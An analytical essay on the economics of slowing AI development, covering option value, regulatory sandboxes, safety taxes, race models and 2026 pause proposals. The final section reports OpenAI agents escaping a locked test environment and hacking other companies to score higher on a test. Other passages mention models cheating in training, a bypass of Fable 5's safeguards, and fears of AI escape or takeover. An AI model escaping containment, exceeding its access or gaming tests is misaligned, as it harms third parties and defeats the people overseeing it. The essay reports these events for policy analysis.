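Without this knowledge, the society's best choice is full speed, worth 95.2 points. Waiting only to learn is therefore worth at most 1.55 points, because it helps only in the one case in ten where the society would otherwise have chosen full speed by mistake and lost 15.5 points.

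This is an upper limit because real evidence is rarely conclusive. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that option value can't exceed the value of the information in the overall decision. If each year of waiting reduced the expected value by 1%, the society should wait no more than about a year and a half, even for a study certain to settle the question.

How long it is worth waiting for evidence depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe is worth −190 points, full speed and slower development have the same expected value, 86.1. Learning which model is right raises that to 92.4, a gain of 6.3 points, which would justify waiting about seven years.

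Economists use "option value" to mean either the value of what people learn by waiting or the net value of waiting. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two are related. If the society loses 1 point by waiting, what it learns is worth up to 1.55 points, but the net gain is at most 0.55. Anyone arguing for a pause needs to show that the net gain is positive.

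Evidence also has to be strong enough to change the decision. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the society prefers going slower only when it gives the pessimistic model more than about 36% weight. To raise that weight from 10% to above 36%, an alarming test result would have to be more than five times as likely under the pessimistic model as under the optimistic one. A test that could give only weaker warnings would be useless, because the society would choose full speed whatever the result. If a catastrophe is worth −190, the society starts out indifferent between the two speeds, so even weak evidence helps.

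A pause that produces no information has no option value. When it ends, the society faces the same choice with the same weights, and it has lost the time. The pause could still be worthwhile for a separate reason, if people used it to make AI safer, as they do in Bostrom's model of delay. If a catastrophe is assigned a value of 0, reducing the risk of going at full speed by 1.55 percentage points would be worth as much as learning for certain which model was right.

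### The case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster. Write μ for the chance that there will be one, and λ for the yearly rate at which it would then arrive. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls at the rate

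λμ(1 − μ)

so no news is good news. Suppose for simplicity that the old technology does not improve. A sector should then adopt the new one when

N − O > μλη × [O/ρ + (d − 1)N / (ρ − g)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, g is the new technology's growth rate, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. After a disaster, each unit of output from the new technology does d units of damage, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The left side is the gain from a year of use. The right side is the yearly chance of getting stuck in a disaster, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

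In an invented case, the new technology starts out 10% more productive than the old one, and a disaster would make it do twice as much damage as good. The chance of a disaster starts at 10%, with λ at 10% a year, η at 50% and ρ at 5%. The sector should wait about 5 years if the technology improves by 3% a year, about 7 years at 4%, and about 10 years at 4.5%.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons to adopt a better technology more slowly, odd as that seems. If a sector cannot stop using the technology, the damage grows faster when the technology does, because misuse is worse when the technology is more capable. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so people lose little by starting a few years late. Both reasons depend on damages being large and growing in proportion to the technology's productivity.

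The sectors that could suffer the least harm should adopt AI first, and adoption should speed up once people are fairly confident that no disaster is coming. Without regulation, companies would adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. They might also adopt in the wrong order. For example, social media companies could profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy. A government that could not set a different tax for each sector could still help by banning AI in the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen.

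### Harms that appear only through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions whether waiting teaches people anything. A laboratory test may show how a chatbot affects one student, but not how schools, teachers and employers adjust once everyone has a chatbot. Some harms become known only after many people have used the technology, so a government that delays its use also delays finding out about them.

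In his model, AI brings a benefit b in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The chance that people discover the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy using AI. If they can withdraw it afterwards, full use in the first period has an expected value of

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

where μ is the chance that AI is harmful and β is the weight on the second period. The last term is the benefit of carrying on if AI proves safe. People might therefore accept an expected loss now to find out.

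The table gives the highest chance of harm at which people should use AI in the first period, if b is 1, d is 3 and β is 0.9. The laboratory tests detect a real harm half the time.

| | No new evidence | Evidence from laboratory tests | Evidence only from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can withdraw AI later | 33% | 33% | 49% |
| People cannot withdraw AI later | 33% | 26% | 37%, but only partial use above 21% |

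(The printed formulas in the January 2024 draft give 90% instead of 49%, and 42% instead of 37%, but they do not follow from the draft's own expressions for expected value.)

Being able to learn about AI by using it makes people bolder when they can reverse their decision. When they can't, it makes optimists more cautious and gives slightly pessimistic people a reason to try AI on a limited scale. Laboratory tests never make early use more attractive, since people can get the results without using AI early.

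One assumption explains why Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, while Gans assumes that it comes only from use. If Gans is right about a particular harm, pausing use has no option value.

Neither assumption fits a tail catastrophe well. People in Gans's model live through a period of harm and then withdraw the technology, which they could not do after extinction. His argument applies much better to misinformation or lost jobs, unless smaller accidents give warning of a larger one. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is reassuring only if a disaster could have happened during the years without one. If the danger starts at a level of capability that no system has reached, ten safe years with weaker systems are little evidence about stronger ones.

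Gans also considers spending to limit harm after it appears, such as on better cybersecurity, and describes this spending as a form of insurance. When evidence comes only from use and people can reverse their decision, it reduces the need to hurry because an undiscovered harm would do less damage. In a newspaper-style commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage.

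### Testing on a few people first

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out how to run such an experiment. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it allows a test on a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system for everyone or order the developer to withdraw it.

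The size of the test depends on how much people would gain later from the information, divided by the net harm expected from each extra user now. Call this ratio R. If the whole population is N and a test on K people would be certain to produce information, the best number of users is

K × (aRN / K)^(1/(1 − a))

up to a maximum of K. The number a is between 0 and 1, and a lower a means that small tests are more informative. Suppose N is 100 million, K is 10 million, a is 0.5 and R is 0.1. The regulator should then allow 2.5 million users, which gives a 50% chance of learning something. If the expected harm per user doubles, R falls to 0.05, and the best test has only 625,000 users and a 25% chance of success.

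A tax on harm would not work as well as a limit on the number of users if developers are more optimistic about safety than the public. A developer that thinks its system is harmless expects to pay no tax, so the tax would not make it more cautious. The regulator could correct for this by charging optimists more, but then every developer would claim to be a pessimist. A limit works even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe.

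Developers sometimes run such tests voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In their model, developers left to themselves test on too many people because they ignore most of the harm to others.

The two-stage rule relies on being able to withdraw the system completely after the test. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case, in which the regulator either allows or forbids the system at the start. But they get this result by giving the second period no weight, which removes the reason to learn. In Gans's model, a partial release can be worthwhile even if nobody can reverse it, because a bad result still stops the remaining people from adopting the technology. For an AI system that could escape human control, even a small test might be too large, so its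 developers would need evidence from a safer source.

### A regulator who knows less than the company

The models so far assume that everyone sees the same evidence. In practice, an AI company learns about its systems before any regulator does, and may accept more risk than the regulator would. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask how a regulator should regulate such a company without knowing what the company will learn or how much risk it will accept.

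In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a firm decides how far to develop it. Developing it further increases the benefit or the harm, and nobody can undo a step. The firm sees everything the regulator sees and perhaps more, but it is less cautious, either because other people bear much of the harm or because it is racing its competitors.

The regulator can use taxes, subsidies, limits or any mixture of them, and can change them as it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the highest expected value in the worst case, considering everything the firm might learn and every attitude to risk it might have. This resembles robust control, except that the uncertainty is about the firm and no penalty restrains the worst case.

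The best policy is an "adaptive sandbox", in which the firm pays no tax on further development until it reaches a hard limit it may not pass. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it were developing the technology itself with only its own information. It raises the limit when new evidence is encouraging and lowers it when the evidence is worrying.

The proof is fairly short. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator would get by controlling development directly, because the firm might know nothing extra. The sandbox does at least as well as direct control, whichever way the firm behaves:

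- If the firm stops before the limit, it must have seen bad news. The regulator is more cautious, so it would also have wanted to stop if it had seen the same news.
- If the firm goes all the way to the limit, development ends exactly where the regulator would have ended it.

A tax below the limit would break this guarantee, because a firm might stop to avoid the tax even when the regulator wanted it to continue. A subsidy would keep the guarantee but encourage the firm to continue after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the untaxed version always does at least as well as any other policy with the same guarantee, and sometimes better, as long as the other policy doesn't alternate between rewarding and penalising development.

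The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later. When the firm reaches the limit, it may say it has excellent evidence that the technology is safe. The regulator can't tell whether this is true or whether the firm is only confident enough to meet its own standard, so it keeps the limit until its own evidence improves.

Drug trials work much like this. A company tests a new drug on a small group of people, then on larger groups. It can abandon the drug at any time, but needs the regulator's permission to start the next phase.

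### When nothing goes wrong

The hard limit matters most because of a pattern Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. A firm keeps developing, sees no disaster and reasonably becomes a little more confident, since a harmful technology would have been more likely to cause trouble by now. But the firm may be confident enough to continue only because it is willing to take large risks. A more cautious person with the same evidence would stop.

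The worked example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a company values a catastrophe at 0 and society values it at −190. Both start by giving the optimistic and pessimistic models equal weight, so both prefer slower development. Suppose also that while development is slow, each new generation of AI carries a fresh 1% risk of catastrophe under the optimistic model and 5% under the pessimistic one.

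Each generation that passes safely slightly favors the optimistic model. After 14 of them, the weight on the pessimistic model falls to 36%, and the company wants to go to full speed. Society would want to wait until 54 have passed, when the weight falls below 10%. If the company sped up after 14, society's expected value would be about 18 points lower than if the company had continued slowly.

In the worst case Koh and Sanguanmoo derive, evidence of harm arrives so slowly that, at every step, seeing none keeps the firm barely willing to continue. The firm always fully develops a beneficial technology, but it often develops a harmful one much too far before discovering the harm. Society can then end up worse off than if the firm had learned nothing, because without learning the firm would have stopped earlier. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this result to question Sam Altman's argument that the best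 way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience.

A regulator can set a fixed-rate tax so that the firm stops at the right point given what everyone believes today, but the tax no longer restrains the firm as it grows more confident. In one example, consumption rises exponentially with development if the technology is beneficial and falls at the same rate if it is harmful. Society's γ, in Jones's sense, is 2. As more development becomes possible, society's worst-case loss under the tax levels off if the firm's γ is 1.6 but grows without limit if it is 1.4.

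That unlimited loss comes partly from an assumption about near-zero consumption that is also used in Weitzman's dismal theorem. The loss becomes finite if extinction is given a fixed value. The argument for a hard limit then depends on the size of the loss and how much benefit the limit prevents when the technology is safe.

### How far to trust the result

The policy with the best guarantee may not be the best on average. If the firm has strong private evidence that its technology is safe, the limit makes society give up benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that this sacrifice is small if the regulator learns quickly, because the limit soon rises. They argue that if the regulator learns slowly, the danger of weak optimism makes a limit sensible anyway. The second argument is less convincing, because it holds only if the regulator thinks very bad combinations of learning and risk-taking are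 reasonably likely.

In a separate model of two competing technologies, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm after it happens often works better than restricting them in advance. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Guerreiro and colleagues find that their testing and approval rule still works when companies can't pay for all the harm they cause, whereas a tax on harm that has already happened does not.

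The sandbox also leaves society dependent on the regulator's judgement, even though it protects against the firm's. A regulator who treats every year without a disaster as strong evidence of safety will raise the limit too soon, even if the firm obeys it perfectly. It would be better to raise the limit after systems pass tests that a dangerous one would probably fail. The regulator must also set the limit before the firm reaches it, because in this model nobody can reverse development.

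Enforcing the limit is harder for AI than for drugs. A drug regulator can count the patients in a trial, but an AI regulator needs a measure of capability that companies can't easily get around. A fixed cap on training computation would allow more capable systems as algorithms improved, regardless of the evidence on safety.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also has only one firm. They represent a race by making that firm more willing to take risks, which is reasonable if the same limit binds every competitor. If some competitors operate abroad or in secret, they may ignore the limit and reach the dangerous level anyway. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave international coordination and political feasibility to later work.

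## What do safety measures cost, and can one developer pay alone?

A regulator can impose the same limit on every company, but AI companies have adopted many of their safety measures voluntarily. A company that does this loses performance, money or time to the safety tax, while its competitors may lose nothing. Whether it can keep this up alone depends on the size of these losses, some of which researchers have measured.

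### Capability lost in training

In an early case, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in 2022 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the new training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work by Lin and colleagues, who found similar losses. They had most success with model merging, which averages the model's parameters from before and after the training, but a small loss remained.

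Newer models reason step by step before they answer, and safety training can damage this ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, once with each of two datasets. Responses in DirectRefusal give short, fixed reasoning and then a refusal, while those in SafeChain reason at length. The researchers then tested the model on mathematics, science and 1,000 new harmful questions.

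| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal instead | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. Training on either dataset took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so almost all of the tax was lost performance.

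The exact size of the loss is uncertain. One of the three reasoning tests, a mathematics competition called AIME, has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40% to 30% with SafeChain is a difference of three questions. Results also varied between models. On the science test, DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point after SafeChain training, but its share of harmful answers fell just from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly.

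Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train a model to reason first and to be safe afterwards. But the LIMO32B result suggests that some of the loss in reasoning ability comes from unsuitable training data and does not make the model safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little because a closely related model had produced the SafeChain examples. The SafeChain paper reported better reasoning on some tests.

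Other researchers have tried to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several methods, such as using safety examples with shorter reasoning and not changing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for safe behaviour that a computer can verify. The paper defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or as zero if performance doesn't drop.

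Some models combine strong reasoning with strong safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI. The study attributes their safety to their ability to reason about a request before answering it. But their developers may simply have put more work into safety, and the ranking doesn't show how well the models would have reasoned without that work.

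### Computing power and wrongful refusals

A developer can also leave the model as it is and add a classifier, a separate AI system that checks conversations and blocks dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested such a system at Anthropic. The system increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 customer conversations. Most of those 19 conversations were probably harmless, since very few customers are trying to build weapons.

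A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower overhead without weaker protection. The system first runs a check that takes very little compute and uses signals the main model already produces as it writes. It sends only suspicious conversations to a classifier that takes more compute. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations.

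The new system's computing cost was one-fortieth that of an intermediate version, which had cost about 50% more than the older type of system. The new system therefore cost about 1/27 as much as the older type. If the older type added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the new one would add a little under 1%.

A tax that small can change a decision. In the worked example, suppose a safeguard reduced the risk as much as slower development but gave up 1 point of capability instead of 10. Its expected value would be 0.986 × 99, or 97.6 points, compared with 95.2 for full speed, so there would be no premium. However, these classifiers cover only some kinds of misuse and would do little about a system that escaped human control.

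### Restrictions instead of delay

Developers can sometimes trade one kind of tax for another. After the restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, Anthropic worked on safeguards for about two more months before releasing a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it moved staff from other teams in the final month to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

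Even then, the safeguards were not very precise. They passed requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions, counting both dangerous and harmless requests. The effect varied widely between users, so most programmers would rarely notice the safeguards, while a biologist could hardly use the new model for work.

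Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. The company chose instead to block almost all biology questions at first and refine the classifier later. In August it cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, though it still blocked subjects such as virology and toxicology. The early release gave other users the model sooner but left biologists with a worse product.

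The next version allows a more direct measurement, because Anthropic offers the same model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, and Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on a programming test called Terminal-Bench 4.0. The safeguards therefore lowered Fable's score by about 5 points, because a weaker model took over some of the tasks. Fable 5.1 still scored well above the previous public version, Fable 5, which scored 42.0%.

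Anthropic also says that users of its programming tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 than in Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from better classifiers, and the rest came from a decision to let the public model search for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had previously blocked. Safeguards can become less disruptive because engineers have found a more efficient way to provide the same protection or because a company has decided to provide less, and only the first is a clear gain. Anthropic adds that Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

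Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the two levels. Biomedical researchers and security experts lose the most capability to the safeguards, and letting them apply for the looser version reduces that loss while keeping the safeguards for everyone else. The company has to check the applicants, and some legitimate users will have to wait or go without access.

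A weakness in the safeguards can also interrupt access to a model. Three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it because researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. It then added a classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, so the interruption may have done little to improve safety.

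### When safety pays for itself

The tax can be negative when people prefer the safer product. InstructGPT lost some points on standard tests, but people preferred a small version's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Self-driving cars are another likely case, since few people would buy one that often crashed, even if it was fast.

Honest behaviour can also make an AI system more useful. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 and less likely to ignore explicit instructions. It also cheated less often in training. Programmers lose time when an AI system hides a fault instead of fixing it, so customers have a reason to want this kind of safety. Anthropic sells the model, however, and its results show only that capability and good behaviour improved together.

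Companies have a commercial reason to adopt measures like these. They have less reason to adopt a safeguard against biological weapons, because it mostly benefits people who are not their customers. A company that pays for such a safeguard may lose business to one that doesn't.

### How competition makes caution expensive

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this problem with a model of a race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it uses an amount X_p for performance and X_s for safety, it gets

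p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

where p is performance and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster. Odds of 19 to 1, for example, mean a 5% chance of disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. The number θ, which has nothing to do with the penalty in robust control, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. A high θ means a large safety tax, and a θ of zero or less means little or none.

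A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d.

A hypothetical example shows why developers may refuse to give up performance for safety. Two equal developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster. A safeguard would reduce a developer's own chance to 1% but lower its performance by 10%. The table gives their expected winnings as a share of the prize, leaving out the cost of computing power and setting d at 0.

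| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither uses the safeguard | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| Only the first uses it | 44.6% | 49.5% |
| Both use it | 49.0% | 49.0% |

Both developers would be better off if both used the safeguard. But whatever the other does, each is better off without it, so neither uses it.

A smaller performance loss would solve the problem. If the safeguard reduced performance by less than about 8%, each developer would use it even if the other did not, because it would also lose the prize in a disaster. With a 10% reduction, a developer would use the safeguard alone only if it expected to lose more than 15% of the value of the prize in a disaster. With a 20% reduction, the expected loss would have to exceed 88%. Cheaper classifiers can therefore make developers willing to use safeguards alone, as well as saving money.

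The people who run AI companies would also die in an extinction, so d could be very large for them. They may still leave out a safeguard if they underestimate the risk or ignore the harm to everyone else.

### Would expensive computing power help?

Making computing power more expensive would slow developers down, but Jensen and colleagues find that it would not always make them safer. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both performance and safety, it multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by

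2^(α − θβ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 2, the odds fall by 29%, because the extra safety work doesn't offset the added risk from the more powerful system. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19%. When the developers are identical, a higher price makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning performance scales faster than safety. Otherwise it makes AI less safe, because the developers also reduce their safety work.

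Jensen and colleagues found this by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, so it is a pattern, not a mathematical proof. The real values of α and θ are also unknown. A government that taxed AI chips to make AI safer would be betting that the cost of safety rises quickly as systems improve. That may well be true of the most powerful systems, but the model does not establish it.

A subsidy for one developer can also help or harm safety, depending on how large a lead it creates. If the subsidy is large enough, competitors have almost no chance of winning, so the favoured developer can put safety first. A small lead can be worse than an even race because it encourages those behind to cut corners. Jensen therefore prefers discounts for developers that pass a safety audit, in a summary of the research titled *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. Helping the more cautious developer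 is not reliably better either, unless its competitor thinks safety is trivially easy.

### Rivals and what they know

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied an earlier race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team starts with a certain ability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus s wins, and the winner's s is the chance that its system does not cause a disaster.

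Suppose every team knows the others' abilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. The second team accepts defeat if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most

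s = Δ / e

With more teams, the second is likely to be closer to the leader, so the leader can afford less safety. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's ability, not even their own | Teams know everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams | 50% | 67% |
| 5 teams | 80% | 83% |

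The risks are so high partly because, in this model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The direction of the results matters more than the numbers. The race becomes more dangerous when there are more rivals and when they know more about each other's abilities, because a leader that knows it is barely ahead has to give up almost all its precautions.

The second result is less general. Jensen and colleagues cite later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which publishing capabilities usually reduces the risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where skimping on safety almost guarantees victory. These models therefore don't justify keeping capabilities secret in every race.

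### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous before it had suitable safeguards. It ended that commitment in February 2026. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had been able to put its existing safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that safeguards for more dangerous models might be impossible without action by other companies and governments. As an example, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that no one could yet reliably protect a model from theft by the most capable states.

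The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It will also publish risk reports and nonbinding safety goals for itself.

The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. A company with a model that could automate AI research, for example, should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not steal or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will work towards these standards but does not promise to meet them if its competitors don't.

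Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe, because the others would continue and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some cases. Anthropic will delay if it has a model that could automate AI research, cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. This commitment applies only while Anthropic keeps its lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

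### Would stopping alone make the world less safe?

The answer depends on whether only the winner of the race can cause a disaster or any developer can. Jensen and colleagues consider both cases. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a careless one has a 20% chance, and the two are equally likely to win.

| Chance of disaster | Both continue | Careful developer stops |
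|---|---|---|
| Only the winner can cause a disaster | 12.5% | 20% |
| Either can cause a disaster | 24% | 20% |

Anthropic's argument works in the first case, because the careful developer might keep the careless one from winning. In the second, the careful developer only adds another source of danger. The argument also assumes that the careless developer would take the same risks without a rival. If having no rival led it to cut its risk to 10%, then in both cases the careful developer would make the world safer by stopping.

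Any developer can use the argument if it believes it is more careful than the others. If several are mistaken about this, each may continue in order to protect the world from the rest.

Williams and Freund assess both sides of the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. They worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a real pause would have been a convincing sign that the company thought the danger serious, and might have led governments to act. They doubt that Anthropic would have the same effect by admitting to high risk in a report while defending a release. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

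They add that Anthropic should do more to get strong regulation, since it itself says companies cannot solve the problem separately. It could also have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. The company largely assesses its own progress, and its risk reports require review by outside experts only in limited circumstances.

But Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. An escape clause in the old policy let the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability level without equivalent ones. The policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached such a level, because doing so could have forced a pause. Williams and Freund welcome the new reports, which cover models the company uses internally as well as those it sells. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company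 would not keep.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits the company with honesty, but complains that it now relies on its own judgment of which arguments are reasonable. This is the new policy's main weakness. Previously, if the company broke its promise, it at least had to explain itself publicly. Now it can continue without breaking any promise, as long as it explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

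### The risk one company adds and the total

Anthropic may now defend a decision to continue partly by its marginal risk, the danger its systems add to the danger from everyone else's. If it does this while the industry's total risk is high, it must explain how its models compare with its competitors', what benefits continuing would bring, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

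A company can sensibly consider its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what others already create, if nothing it does will affect the others. But if every company does this, they may all continue when the total risk is unacceptable. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Any four of them create a total risk of 18.5%, and the fifth raises it to 22.6%, so each adds only about 4 percentage points. If each continues whenever it adds less than 5 points, all five will continue, even if society would accept a total risk of at most 10%.

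The problem is worse when the dangers overlap. Suppose the first system of a certain kind creates a 20% chance of catastrophe, and building more doesn't raise that chance. If four companies are going to build one anyway, the fifth adds no risk by building one too. The same is true of each of the five, but the catastrophe couldn't happen if none of them built one.

The break-even rule gives different results for one company acting alone and for all five acting together, and both are correct. If success is worth 100 points and a catastrophe 0, a company acting alone should give up nothing, because stopping would not reduce the risk. The five together should be willing to give up as much as 20 points, because they could reduce the risk by all stopping.

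A company also has a reason to understate the risk it adds. Williams and Freund criticize the old policy's escape clause for this reason, and the temptation remains whenever the company relies on marginal risk. Anthropic promises to admit when its models pose a large risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. That would better inform the public and governments but would not reduce the risk.

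Society could instead set a limit on the total risk and divide it between developers. If the limit were 10% and five developers had independent risks, each could have at most a 2.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a sixth joined, each developer's limit would have to fall to 1.7%. Someone would have to measure those risks and stop any developer that exceeded its limit, and no developer has the power to do that to its rivals.

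## Would the slowdowns proposed in 2026 be worth their cost?

No AI company can make its rivals slow down, so most people who proposed a slowdown in 2026 wanted governments to arrange one. Some asked only for the means to slow down later, while others wanted a worldwide ban with no end date.

### From an open letter to a ban

The proposal in the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* would give up the least capability. Employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz argues that without this groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The tools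 would preserve the option to slow down while giving up little capability, since nobody has to slow down until the evidence justifies it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues for slowing down now, for two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

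He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from studying them. He argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

Amodei's November proposal is more specific. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping or pausing development altogether. He believes that AI can be built safely, that its benefits are great, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first.

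Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85.

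The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The country would also seek international agreements to prevent anyone else from building it, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That could cover much less powerful systems than the word usually suggests, possibly including some that people already use.

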